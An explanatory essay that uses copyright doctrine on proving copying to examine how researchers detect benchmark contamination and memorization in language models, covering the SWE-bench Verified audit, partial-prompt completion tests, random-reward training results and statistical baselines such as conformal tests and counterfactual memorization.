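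An evaluator can use the distinction behind that dispute without settling it. The telephone number is harmless in copyright law, but it is about as clear a case of memorization as one could find, because nobody can derive a stranger's number. The strength of copyright protection also doesn't indicate the strength of the evidence for memorization. A list of arbitrary numbers has thin protection or none, while Super Mario has thick protection but appears in so many pictures that an evaluator can learn little from a likeness about which of them a model saw. Haviv and colleagues suggest a question for copyright tests that evaluators also need to ask: would similar outputs have arisen without access to the original work?

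### Unprotected material can still prove copying

Ebel had to separate the two issues in *Gates Rubber*. Gates made rubber belts for industrial machinery and had a program that calculated which belt a customer needed. The formulas were public, but the program also used constants that Gates had worked out from many hours of tests. A Gates employee, Steven Piderit, left for a competitor, Bando, and wrote a similar program there. The trial judge found that Piderit had copied Gates's program and that Bando had infringed its copyright, relying heavily on the matching constants.

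Ebel ruled that the constants were facts about how much load a belt can carry, so copyright did not protect them and the trial judge should have filtered them out before deciding on infringement. But Ebel also called Bando's use of them "strong evidence on the factual issue of copying". When the case returned to the trial court, the order in *Gates Rubber v. Bando* (1995) allowed the constants to be considered only on that issue.

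The programs also shared two faults. Both went ahead with a calculation after flagging it as impossible, and both jumped to the wrong menu if the cursor was over a certain character. Ebel treated these faults much like the constants, as possible evidence of copying but not as protectable material. He also cautioned that the same symptoms may not come from the same mistake, which applies to any argument from shared errors. An expert had testified that these faults had different causes in the two programs.

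Ebel warned that a court that filters first and compares afterward throws away evidence that it may need. He suggested comparing the two programs whole, to decide whether the defendant copied, and filtering only to decide whether the copying was unlawful. Walker, by contrast, wanted courts to disregard similarities in efficient structure. The two judges can both be right because they were discussing different kinds of unprotected material. Most good programmers might choose the same efficient structure. Gates's constants depended on its own tests and on its engineers' judgment about which result best represented each group, so a competitor starting from scratch would probably have arrived at somewhat different numbers. (There was some evidence that a competitor could have recovered a few of them by trial and error.)

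Public-domain text is a clearer example of material that courts filter out even though it can be strong evidence of copying. Suppose a programmer tests a printing routine with three sentences from a forgotten sermon of 1850, and the same three sentences turn up in a rival's program. Anyone may copy the sermon, so a court would filter the sentences out. But two programmers are very unlikely to have picked them independently, so the match is excellent evidence that one program came from the other or that both came from some shared source.

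AI-generated text is becoming another example. In *Copyright Litigation After Generative AI*, Noti-Victor (2026) notes that courts and regulators increasingly deny copyright to such text while protecting what a human author adds to it. Readers often can't tell the two apart, so courts will have to investigate how a work was made before they can filter it. A strange phrase written by a chatbot may be free for anyone to use, but it is just as unlikely to appear twice by chance as one a person wrote.

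The opposite error is to treat a match as strong evidence of copying because copyright protects the matching material. A match on `age >= 18` would be no better evidence if a court ruled that copyright covered the line.

### What an evaluator can keep

A part of the filter applies to AI evaluations if courts justify it by what an independent author would have done, but not if it rests only on who should own something. None of these judges were considering AI benchmarks, so the table is an inference from their reasons, not a statement of law.

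| What courts remove | Does the ground carry over? | What decides the weight of a match |
|---|---|---|
| The efficient way to do a task | Mostly | Whether most competent solvers would find it |
| What hardware, file formats or other programs require | Yes | Whether an independent solver faced the same requirement |
| Standard practice | Yes, by degree | How common the practice is |
| Public-domain material | No | How likely a solver was to choose that material |
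| Facts | No | Whether others would find and record the same facts in the same form |
| Ideas and processes | Partly | How many other approaches a solver might have taken |

Even the efficiency ground needs adjusting for evaluations. Merger can apply when two workable options remain, but a match on one of them is still a little evidence of copying. If independent solvers pick each option half the time and a copier always reproduces the original, a match has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. Ten such matches would give a ratio of 1,024 if the choices were independent, although choices in a program seldom are. A court can filter out all ten and still define the copyright, but an evaluator who did so might discard the best evidence available. A match on an efficient method can also be informative, even where merger applies, if the method is so ingenious that few solvers would find it.

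Similarities that come from requirements outside the program are safer to discount, provided the solver knew about those requirements. Altai's eight programmers had a description of the operating system services, which helps explain why their program requested services similar to Adapter's. If a benchmark's reference solution uses a rare file format that the task never mentions, outside requirements do not explain why a model's answer uses it too.

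Abstraction remains useful because a model might copy the unusual structure of a solution while renaming every variable. But one decision can show up at several levels, such as the organizational chart, the parameter lists and the code, and look like several matches. Park dealt with a similar problem in the Sheeran case. The firm's expert wanted to add a bass line that the sheet music did not contain, arguing that it was the most obvious one to play with the written chords. Park replied that such an obvious bass line would add nothing to the originality of the combination, since it just followed the chords. For the same reason, it would add almost nothing to the evidence of copying.

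The comparison step requires the largest change. Courts weigh how important the copied material is to the plaintiff's program, and Walker accepted that the few remaining parameter lists and macros could be set aside partly because they contributed so little. But the importance of material is a poor guide to whether anyone copied it. The fictitious entries in Rural's telephone directory were useless to its readers, yet their appearance in Feist's directory showed that Feist had copied from Rural.

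Walker preferred to filter the plaintiff's program rather than the defendant's, which the trial judge had filtered. In a 1998 brief that Digital Law Online reproduces, five computer scientists, including the court's own expert from *Altai*, warned that a plaintiff who reads the defendant's code first can "mine" it for resemblances. They accepted that plaintiffs need some access to that code to know where to look, but proposed that the court then filter the relevant part of the plaintiff's program without considering the defendant's code at all. An evaluator can use much the same safeguard by marking the free choices in a reference solution before reading the model's answer. Otherwise, the evaluator can easily find a match first and then decide that it was a free choice.

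## The view that reproducing a benchmark's text shows contamination

If a model produces the wording of a benchmark item or its reference solution without being given it, many AI researchers conclude that the text was in the model's training data. Courts can infer copying in much the same way, when a defendant had access to a work and the match is too close to be a coincidence. A prominent example of the researchers' reasoning is OpenAI's audit *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), which explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that widely used coding benchmark.

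### Access is nearly certain

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a real bug report or feature request with the code change a human programmer made in response. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the change, and writes a patch. It does not see the tests used to check whether the patch works.

All of this material is public. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) thought it safe to assume that current and future models have likely trained on the projects' code, its later changes and the bug reports. Nearly half the problems come from one project, the web framework Django, and half date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), had already warned that models trained on internet text were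 likely to be contaminated.

In mathematics, researchers can sometimes search a model's training data for a benchmark's text. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) searched the published training data of OLMo 2 for problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH benchmark. A 15-word run from the middle of the problem appeared in the data for 183 of the 346 problems long enough to supply one. A 25-word run, which is very unlikely to match by chance, appeared for 77 of the 219 problems long enough.

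### Details that nobody supplied

Besides access, the view relies on models producing details that were not in the prompt. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a bug report and the name of the project, but none of its code, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

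A programmer who knew Django well might do the same without having seen the particular bug. Liang and colleagues therefore tested o3 on newer reports from the same projects, where it scored 59 percent, and on reports from other popular projects, where it scored 55 percent. (Their text gives 53 percent as the highest score on outside projects, but their chart shows slightly higher scores.) General familiarity with the 12 projects should have helped with the newer reports too, unless those reports concerned newer files.

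Clearer problem descriptions probably account for only part of the gap. Reviewers chose the problems in SWE-bench Verified for their clarity, which could make the right file easier to guess, but o3 still scored 69 percent on a sample of problems from the original SWE-bench outside the Verified set.

In another experiment, the models saw the lines of code just before a change and had to write what came next. They reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 12 to 32 percent of problems. This is weaker evidence, because many of the fixes are tiny. According to Brand and Denain, fixes that an engineer could make in under 15 minutes change five lines on average, and a block can be even shorter. Liang and colleagues themselves note that any working fix will share some text with the original.

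### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified to remove faulty problems from the original SWE-bench. In 2024, 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of its problems, three to each problem, and OpenAI discarded any in which at least one reviewer found a serious flaw. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. The audit was meant to determine whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

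OpenAI selected 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found that 59.4 percent of the problems had material flaws in the tests or the description, which made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the most capable model or person.

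| Result of the review | Share of the 138 | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require implementation details that the description does not give | 35.5% | 49 | The tests import a function by the name `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions |
| Tests check features that the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 | The original change fixed three bugs, but the description covers one |
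| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 | |
| No material flaw | 40.6% | 56 | |

OpenAI picked problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, 82 of the 500, or 16.4 percent, would be flawed. That is well above the 5 to 10 percent that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier, after judging 14 of 40 particularly hard problems invalid.

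The flawed tests were useful for detecting contamination because they required names that the task didn't state. A programmer could do the task well and still have no way to work out those names, which makes them a bit like the fictitious entries in Rural's telephone directory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1.

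Such a pass is stronger evidence of contamination for some flaws than for others. OpenAI concedes that some models might create a function named `get_annotation` on their own, and a thorough engineer might fix neighboring bugs that the description leaves out. OpenAI does not report how many attempts GPT-5.2 needed, or how many of the 31 problems a model without exposure would have solved. The `edit_only` parameter appears in Django's public release notes, so GPT-5.2 could have learned about it without seeing the patch or the benchmark. Under Angulo and colleagues' scheme, that would still count as derivative contamination.

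Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made the same problem more acute in April 2026 by scoring 93.9 percent, a figure discussed in *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* on the forum LessWrong. If the 82 flawed problems were impossible without exposure, no unexposed model could score above 83.6 percent. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least about 50 of the flawed ones. It may have learned the missing details in training, or guessed them better than the engineers expected. Some of the problems may also have been less flawed than OpenAI thought.

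### Questioning the models

To see how far contamination extended, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each problem's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. It could take up to 15 turns, change its approach as it went, and write the opening words of the other model's reply.

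After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the problem the reply contained and graded the signs of contamination from "none" to "strong". Another judge checked the strong cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI staff reviewed the published examples by hand. For some problems, each of the three models reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the problem description, and in one case the reproduced text included a code comment word for word. OpenAI concluded that all three had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training.

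The published examples support that modest conclusion fairly well. But OpenAI does not report how many problems received each grade, so "at least some" could mean a handful or most of the 500. Reproducing a patch under questioning also does not show that the model relied on it when solving the problem. OpenAI makes the stronger claim that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure in training. The 31 near-impossible problems are better evidence for that claim than the questioning, because the model passed the tests for those problems.

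OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks. The same questioning had found some contamination there too, but the signs were much rarer and milder, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. SWE-bench Pro is the closest thing to a control in the audit. If GPT-5 could routinely get models to produce matching patches they had never seen, it should have gotten many matches on SWE-bench Pro as well. The comparison is imperfect because a longer patch is harder to reproduce in full, even after the same exposure.

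Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The reason this time was task quality, not contamination. Some tests again required details that the prompt did not contain. A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 tasks, remarked that such tests measure a model's ability to "read maintainers' minds (or to have memorized them)".

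The audit also found the opposite fault in SWE-bench Pro, which adds a list of requirements to each task. These often describe how the gold patch works in more detail than is needed to pass the tests, so a model that matches those details may simply have followed its instructions.

### The partial-prompt completion test

OpenAI's questioning was elaborate and is hard to repeat exactly. A simpler test, which researchers often use on mathematics benchmarks, has three steps:

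1. Cut each problem after a fixed share of its text, such as the first 60 percent.
2. Give the model that opening as plain text and let it continue, always taking the most probable next token.
3. Compare the continuation with the real ending. An exact match is the strictest standard. A looser one is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps.

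*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MATH-500 that begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given that opening, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B continued "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power?" and then reached the correct answer, 7. Nothing in the opening suggests perfect powers or the number 2^24. Meta's similarly sized Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question, about divisors.

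Wu and colleagues ran the test on six benchmarks. The table shows how often two of the models they tested reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60 percent.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
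| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The most telling comparison is between the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-Math-7B came out between the two contests, and it completed the text of six of the 30 problems from 2024 but none from 2025. The contest's style hardly changes from year to year, so familiarity with that style is unlikely to explain the difference, although 30 problems is a small sample.

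MinervaMath is older than the model, yet the model completed only one of its 272 problems, so a model will not necessarily reproduce a benchmark just because it is public. The length of the missing text may be one reason. Anand found that after a 60 percent cut, the typical MinervaMath problem has 22 words left to complete, compared with 11 for MATH-500.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models reached the right answer from an incomplete question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 53.6 percent of MATH-500 problems and Llama3.1-8B for 2.4 percent. But Llama3.1-8B answered only 1.6 percent of the complete questions correctly in the same setting, so the version of Llama that Meta had tuned to follow instructions is a fairer comparison. Its accuracy fell from 43.6 percent on complete questions to 15.0 percent on incomplete ones, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's fell only from 72.2 to 53.6 percent.

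However, the right answers are weaker evidence than the completed questions. A model that has memorized only the question can fill in the missing part and then solve the problem like any other. Wu and colleagues suspect that the training data also contained worked solutions, because the model's answers to incomplete questions came with coherent reasoning. But a model solving a question it had recalled would also produce coherent reasoning.

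### Rereading gains from reinforcement learning

The Qwen results mattered because many researchers were using these models to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a program gives each of the model's attempts at a problem a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and training makes rewarded responses more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards and by 21.4 points with random ones. The model could hardly have learned new mathematics from random rewards, since they carry no information about which answers are right.

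Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Either training was bringing out memorized answers, or Qwen was so good at mathematics that even meaningless feedback helped it. If the second were true, random rewards should also work on problems the model had never seen. They therefore wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations, and trained the model on expressions with 5 and 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They concluded that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

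They also proposed a mechanism based on clipping, which limits how far training can move a token's probability from its old value, here by 20 percent in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. With random rewards, training therefore pushes back on average when such a token becomes much less likely, but never when it becomes more likely. If contamination has already made the right answers very probable, this bias favors them.

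Shao and colleagues blame the same bias but think it strengthens a habit rather than memorized answers. Qwen often reasons by writing code, even when it cannot run the code, and tends to do better when it reasons this way. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of responses that use code rose from about 65 percent to over 90 percent with spurious rewards.

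Much of the gain may come from the model adapting to the chat format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6 percent on MATH-500 when Wu and colleagues used the official chat format and 72.2 percent when they left it out, a difference of 21.6 points without any training. They observe that the apparent gains from training largely bring the model back up to this higher level, which they interpret as a sign of recall. But a model that had memorized nothing could also do badly in an unsuitable format and recover as training adapted it to that format.

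The arithmetic experiment doesn't isolate the effect of contamination either. Its long calculations are new, but they also differ from the worded problems in MATH-500 in many other ways, and its correct rewards gave partial credit for close answers.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random-reward training on meaningless strings of tokens had sharply different results depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a math problem. The pattern appeared in OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, which suggests that random rewards can reinforce useful behavior even when the training prompts contain no real problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effects of clipping under random rewards mainly to changes in how varied the model's outputs are. Its argument that its training problems were uncontaminated is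 weak because it relies on their absence from the sources that Qwen's developers listed.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the cause unsettled, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It finds that the studies agree that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful. This second point has had the more lasting effect on how researchers read such results. A Qwen model's gain on MATH-500 is no longer good evidence that a training method improves reasoning, unless the gain also appears on newer problems and preferably in other model families.

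### What the inference assumes

The view assumes that a model would rarely produce a text it had never seen. This is plausible for the question about 2^24, whose ending the model could have written in many other ways, but much less plausible for a one-line bug fix. Anand tested the assumption with seven models on 60 recent competition problems and found no exact matches when the models saw 40 or 60 percent of the text, but some when they saw 80 percent. OpenAI reported no comparable figure for its questioning, such as how often GPT-5 could get a matching patch from a model trained before the human fix existed.

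## The view that a match counts only above what unexposed models produce

A match is evidence of memorization only if it would have been less likely without exposure to the text. Some researchers therefore think that nobody should call a match memorization without a baseline for how often it would happen without exposure. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue for this view in detail in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. One of the coauthors is the copyright scholar Mark Lemley. Lemley and Cooper (2026) disclose in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that Lemley has represented defendants in copyright suits over AI, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

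An extreme example shows why the baseline matters. Cooper and colleagues gave Wikipedia passages to a chat version of OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, and asked it to repeat them word for word. Because the prompt contained the passages, the model could repeat them without having memorized them. It succeeded with 70.1 percent of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6 percent of 3,000 passages it had never seen.

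Less obvious methods can fail in the same way. One published test counts a text as memorized if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. With a slightly altered success criterion, the search found a 14-token prompt for a well-known 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The second prompt reused words from the remark, which made the task easier, but the method allows that.

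OpenAI's questioning of other models could have a similar weakness despite its screening for leaks, because GPT-5 held the gold patch.

### Setting the bar with unseen text

Cooper and colleagues run the same procedure on texts they suspect a model has memorized and on matched controls. The controls come from the same kind of source and have the same format and length, but the model cannot have seen them in training. They score each text, usually by the probability that the model produces it exactly after a given prompt. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens.

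The next step is a conformal test, a standard statistical method that ranks the suspected text among the controls. With N controls, the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspected text) ÷ (N + 1)

If the model never saw the suspected text, and the evaluator picked it in the same way as the controls, its score is one more draw from the same distribution as theirs. Without ties, it is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places when ranked with the N control scores, so it has a K in N + 1 chance of landing in the top K. To keep the false-positive rate at or below a chosen level, the evaluator multiplies that level by N + 1 and rounds down to get K. The suspected text's score must then exceed the Kth-highest control score.

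With 99 controls and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, K is 0.05 × 100, or 5. Suppose the five highest control scores are 0.62, 0.41, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.15. A suspected patch scoring 0.20 passes because only four controls score at least as high, so p is (1 + 4) ÷ 100, or 5 percent. A patch scoring exactly 0.15 fails because five controls score at least as high, which raises p to 6 percent.

With 99 controls, the smallest possible p is 1/100. An evaluator who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent needs at least 999 controls. The 5 percent false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls the evaluator might have drawn. By the formula Cooper and colleagues give for independent draws, the actual rate for one set of 99 would usually fall between 2 and 10 percent.

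The rate applies to each item separately, so testing all 500 problems of a benchmark the model had never seen would produce about 25 false alarms. The simplest correction that keeps the chance of even one false alarm to 5 percent would take 9,999 controls. Cooper and colleagues mention a less demanding alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items.

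A text that fails to beat the threshold may still be memorized. If the model can easily predict the controls, the threshold is high, and memorization cannot raise the score much further. A one-line fix such as `age >= 18` would probably never beat the threshold, whether the model remembered it or worked it out.

### Results on Wikipedia

For their main experiment, Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, all in the training data of OLMo 2 32B. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after training ended. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to produce the next 10 or 50. The table's first two rows show exact matches when the model always picks its most probable next token. The other two rows are based on the probability of the whole ending, at a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent.

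| | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages matched exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| Control floor | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability an ending must exceed | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that probability, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

For the short endings, the control floor is about 24 percent of the match rate on training passages (1.84 ÷ 7.54). Cooper and colleagues describe that share as false positives, but add that the comparison does not show that any particular ending was not memorized. The model may have memorized some endings that it could also have predicted. The 24 percent therefore estimates the share of matches that would have occurred even without training on the passages, and the share that actually arose without memorization could be smaller.

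The longer endings produced fewer exact matches but stronger evidence of memorization. Unseen 50-token endings almost never match, so even a one-in-100,000 probability of a match stands out. Very short endings are close to useless because they often match without exposure, about 22 percent of the time at three tokens.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reports that fine-tuned models (models given further training on a narrower set of texts) can reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that nobody can tell how much of this is memorization, because the paper has no controls. Its measure counts runs of only five words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt, and its prompts contain detailed summaries of the text. Cooper gives the usual minimum for a match as 50 tokens,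 or roughly 37 words, and accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine.

The partial-prompt test on MATH-500 could not meet a 50-token standard either, because it usually leaves far too few words to complete. A fixed minimum length would rule out most of the problems, but a matched comparison can still use them if the controls are good.

Good controls are hard to find, even when the training data is public. An exhaustive check found that 12 of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained older text, which the model could have seen. Ten of them were among the highest-scoring controls, so they raised the threshold. Removing all 12 increased the estimated share of memorized 50-token endings from 0.44 to 3.06 percent at the strictest setting. Contaminated controls therefore cause the test to miss memorized text. Controls that are harder to predict than the suspected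 texts lower the threshold, so the test flags too much.

For a coding benchmark, the natural controls are bugs fixed after the model's training ended. Liang and colleagues ran a rough version of this test when they compared o3 on older and newer bug reports. But the two sets may also have differed in other ways, and no threshold can correct for that.

### Four books and their successors

Cooper and colleagues could not use the conformal test on a single book because its overlapping passages are not separate draws from a population. Instead, they paired four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with books that the same authors published after its training ended. For each stretch of 50 tokens, they computed the probability that the model would reproduce the next 50 exactly. The highest score in the newer book became the threshold for the older one. Before setting this threshold, they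 removed quotations of older text, such as the lines from Poe's "The Raven" that recur in the newest *Hunger Games* novel.

The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Even fairly predictable prose can have a probability this small. If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.38, the passage has a probability of about 10⁻²¹. By this standard the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one passage from the fourth book, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, exceeded the threshold, although the whole book was in the training data.

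One control book is weak support for a threshold, and it does not provide a false-positive rate. However, the results do not depend much on the exact threshold. When Cooper and colleagues raised each threshold by a factor of 100,000, the first three books still had 55.6, 46.4 and 28.4 percent of their text above it.

A model that has memorized a passage in this sense may never reproduce it in practice. Someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* could be reproduced within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that a model can also reproduce within a realistic number of attempts. A model taking a coding benchmark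 usually gets far fewer than 100,000 attempts, so it would almost never reproduce a whole patch whose probability was this low.

### Training models with and without a text

Matched comparisons always leave some doubt about whether the seen and unseen texts are really alike. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, avoid the problem by keeping the text the same and changing the model:

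counterfactual memorization of a text = average accuracy on it of models trained with it − average accuracy on it of models trained without it

Accuracy here is how often a model's top guess for the next token is right. If models trained with the website patch wrote `age >= 18` in 90 percent of attempts and models trained without it did so in 80 percent, the same subtraction would give 0.1. For the comment about Marta, the rates might be 0.6 and 0.001, a difference of about 0.6.

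Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three datasets, giving every model a random quarter of about 2 million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. A notice in all capitals scored 0.65, and a news report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. A formulaic article about new stock options scored only 0.04, because models could predict most of it from similar articles about other companies. Some very difficult texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them had not learned them.

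A low score can mislead an evaluator when the training data contains many copies of the text. If a benchmark problem is on 50 websites, removing one copy changes little, because the model still trains on the other 49. That was useful to Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to separate the memorization of rare text from that of common text. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could have derived the answer has to remove every copy and close equivalent. Retraining a large modern model hundreds of times is also far too expensive, and outsiders can't do it at all without the training data.

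### A cheaper ratio

A substitute that needs only one finished model comes from Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*. It compares how likely the model is to produce an ending after its own opening and after other openings:

prior-aware ratio = P(ending, after its own opening) ÷ average P(ending, after random openings)

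The random openings come from the training data. Tiwari and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The name is a common placeholder, so the model could give it a high probability without having memorized that sentence. They count a text as memorized only if the model is reasonably likely to produce the ending and the ratio is above a cutoff. The ratio was 2.9 for a phrase about a tributary of Saginaw Bay and 3,358 for one about the obscure Autonomie Club.

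For the largest OPT and Llama models tested, 55 to 90 percent of the sequences that would have counted as memorized on probability alone failed the ratio test. Four-token names failed most often. Even among 1,000 passages known to occur only once in the training data, about 40 percent failed.

These percentages depend heavily on the cutoff. Tiwari and colleagues set it at the average ratio for sequences that language models predict easily, and they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a fixed false-positive rate. They also checked the ratio against counterfactual memorization for 50 names in Wikipedia text, retraining a small model without each one. The correlation was 0.71, which is high enough to rank items roughly but too low to decide whether a single item was memorized.

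A more basic problem is that common text can be memorized too. *Train Once, Answer All* reports that many of the passages a small OLMo model could complete word for word were software licenses and other boilerplate. A license probably follows many different openings, so it may well fail the ratio test, even though no model derives its wording from general knowledge.

The ratio can also falsely suggest memorization. The code `age >= 18` is very unlikely to follow a random piece of web text, but it is the obvious next step after a bug report about turning away 18-year-olds. The ratio would therefore be very large even for a model that had never seen the patch, because the random openings do not contain the problem. Prior-aware memorization can separate unusual text from common text, but not a remembered answer from one that the model derived from the question. An evaluator needs controls that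 pose a problem of their own, and some researchers have used recent math problems this way.

### Text that models complete after its removal

Liu and colleagues found that models retrained without certain passages could still complete many of them. Tiwari and colleagues cite this as evidence that models can reproduce text by generalizing from related text. If models can do this, a completed passage looks like poor evidence of memorization.

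Cooper and colleagues reply that the models had in effect seen the text, because the deletion left near-duplicates behind. They count a text as part of the training data if the data contained something close enough to it. On that definition, completing the passage is still a sign of memorization.

Liu and colleagues' own findings mostly support this reply. They searched the original training data for text close to a few randomly chosen passages that the retrained models could still complete, and found near-duplicates every time. They found no case of what they call creative generalization in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. (The two teams also overlap, since Percy Liang is an author of both papers.)

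The disagreement is therefore largely about which texts count as training data. For benchmarks, the broader definition is better. A model that learned a fix from a lightly edited copy of the program did not derive it, even if a search for the exact patch finds nothing.

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues is harder to answer with a broader definition. They took recent texts, including part of a news article and a company blog post, and made up to 2,000 scrambled versions of each. In some versions, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. In others, they randomly switched letters between upper and lower case. After brief training on these versions, models could often produce the original text. Even a model with half a billion parameters did so when every other token was random.

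No single scrambled version was close to the original, so a rule based on close copies would classify the text as unseen, even though the training data contained it, spread over many examples. Liu and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer could scramble a benchmark this way and train on it without triggering the usual overlap checks. A matched comparison could still catch this, because it measures the model's behavior. The evaluator would only have to make sure that nobody had done the same with the controls.

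### Near access-freeness

Others have tried to build the comparison into the model itself. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, define a property called near access-freeness. For every copyrighted work in the training data, they imagine a "safe" model that never had access to that work. The real model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every output:

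P(output from the real model) ≤ 2ᵏ × P(output from the safe model)

This is the stricter of their two main versions. The allowed difference, k, is measured in bits, so if k is 10, the real model can be at most 1,024 times as likely as the safe model to produce any given text. If the safe model has a 10⁻³⁰ probability of reproducing a poem by accident, the real model's probability is then at most about 10⁻²⁷, even if it trained on the poem.

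The bound works much like a cap on the likelihood ratio of a match. A ratio of 600, as in the example of the comment about Marta, corresponds to about 9.2 bits, and a ratio of 1.125 to less than 0.2. (The correspondence is only approximate, because a model that has seen a text can still derive it.)

One way to build such a model is to split the training data in two so that each work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, and these are then scaled up to add to 1. Suppose each model reproduces one work from its own half in 50 percent of its outputs, and neither produces the other's. The combined model then reproduces neither work. The guarantee fails if copies of a work end up in both halves, so the method depends on finding duplicates, as Liu and colleagues' deletions did.

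Vyas and colleagues accept that a safe model will print a poem if the prompt contains the poem and asks for it. They compare this to pasting text into a word processor, where the software isn't to blame for the copying. The property allows it because the real model is no more likely than the safe one to print the poem. Cooper and colleagues also make no claim about such prompts in their test.

### "Could have" is no defense in copyright

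Near access-freeness measures whether a similar output could have arisen without access, but copyright infringement depends on whether the defendant copied. Vyas and colleagues themselves begin with a 1970 appeals court opinion, *Roth Greeting Cards v. United Card Co.*, which requires that the similarity be "caused by the defendant's having copied". Someone who traced a greeting card has copied it, even if they could have designed the same card alone. Independent creation protects only people who did create the work independently.

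*Feist* illustrates the same distinction. Feist could have gathered nearly all of Rural's listings itself, but the Supreme Court still treated them as copied. Feist won only because facts can't be copyrighted.

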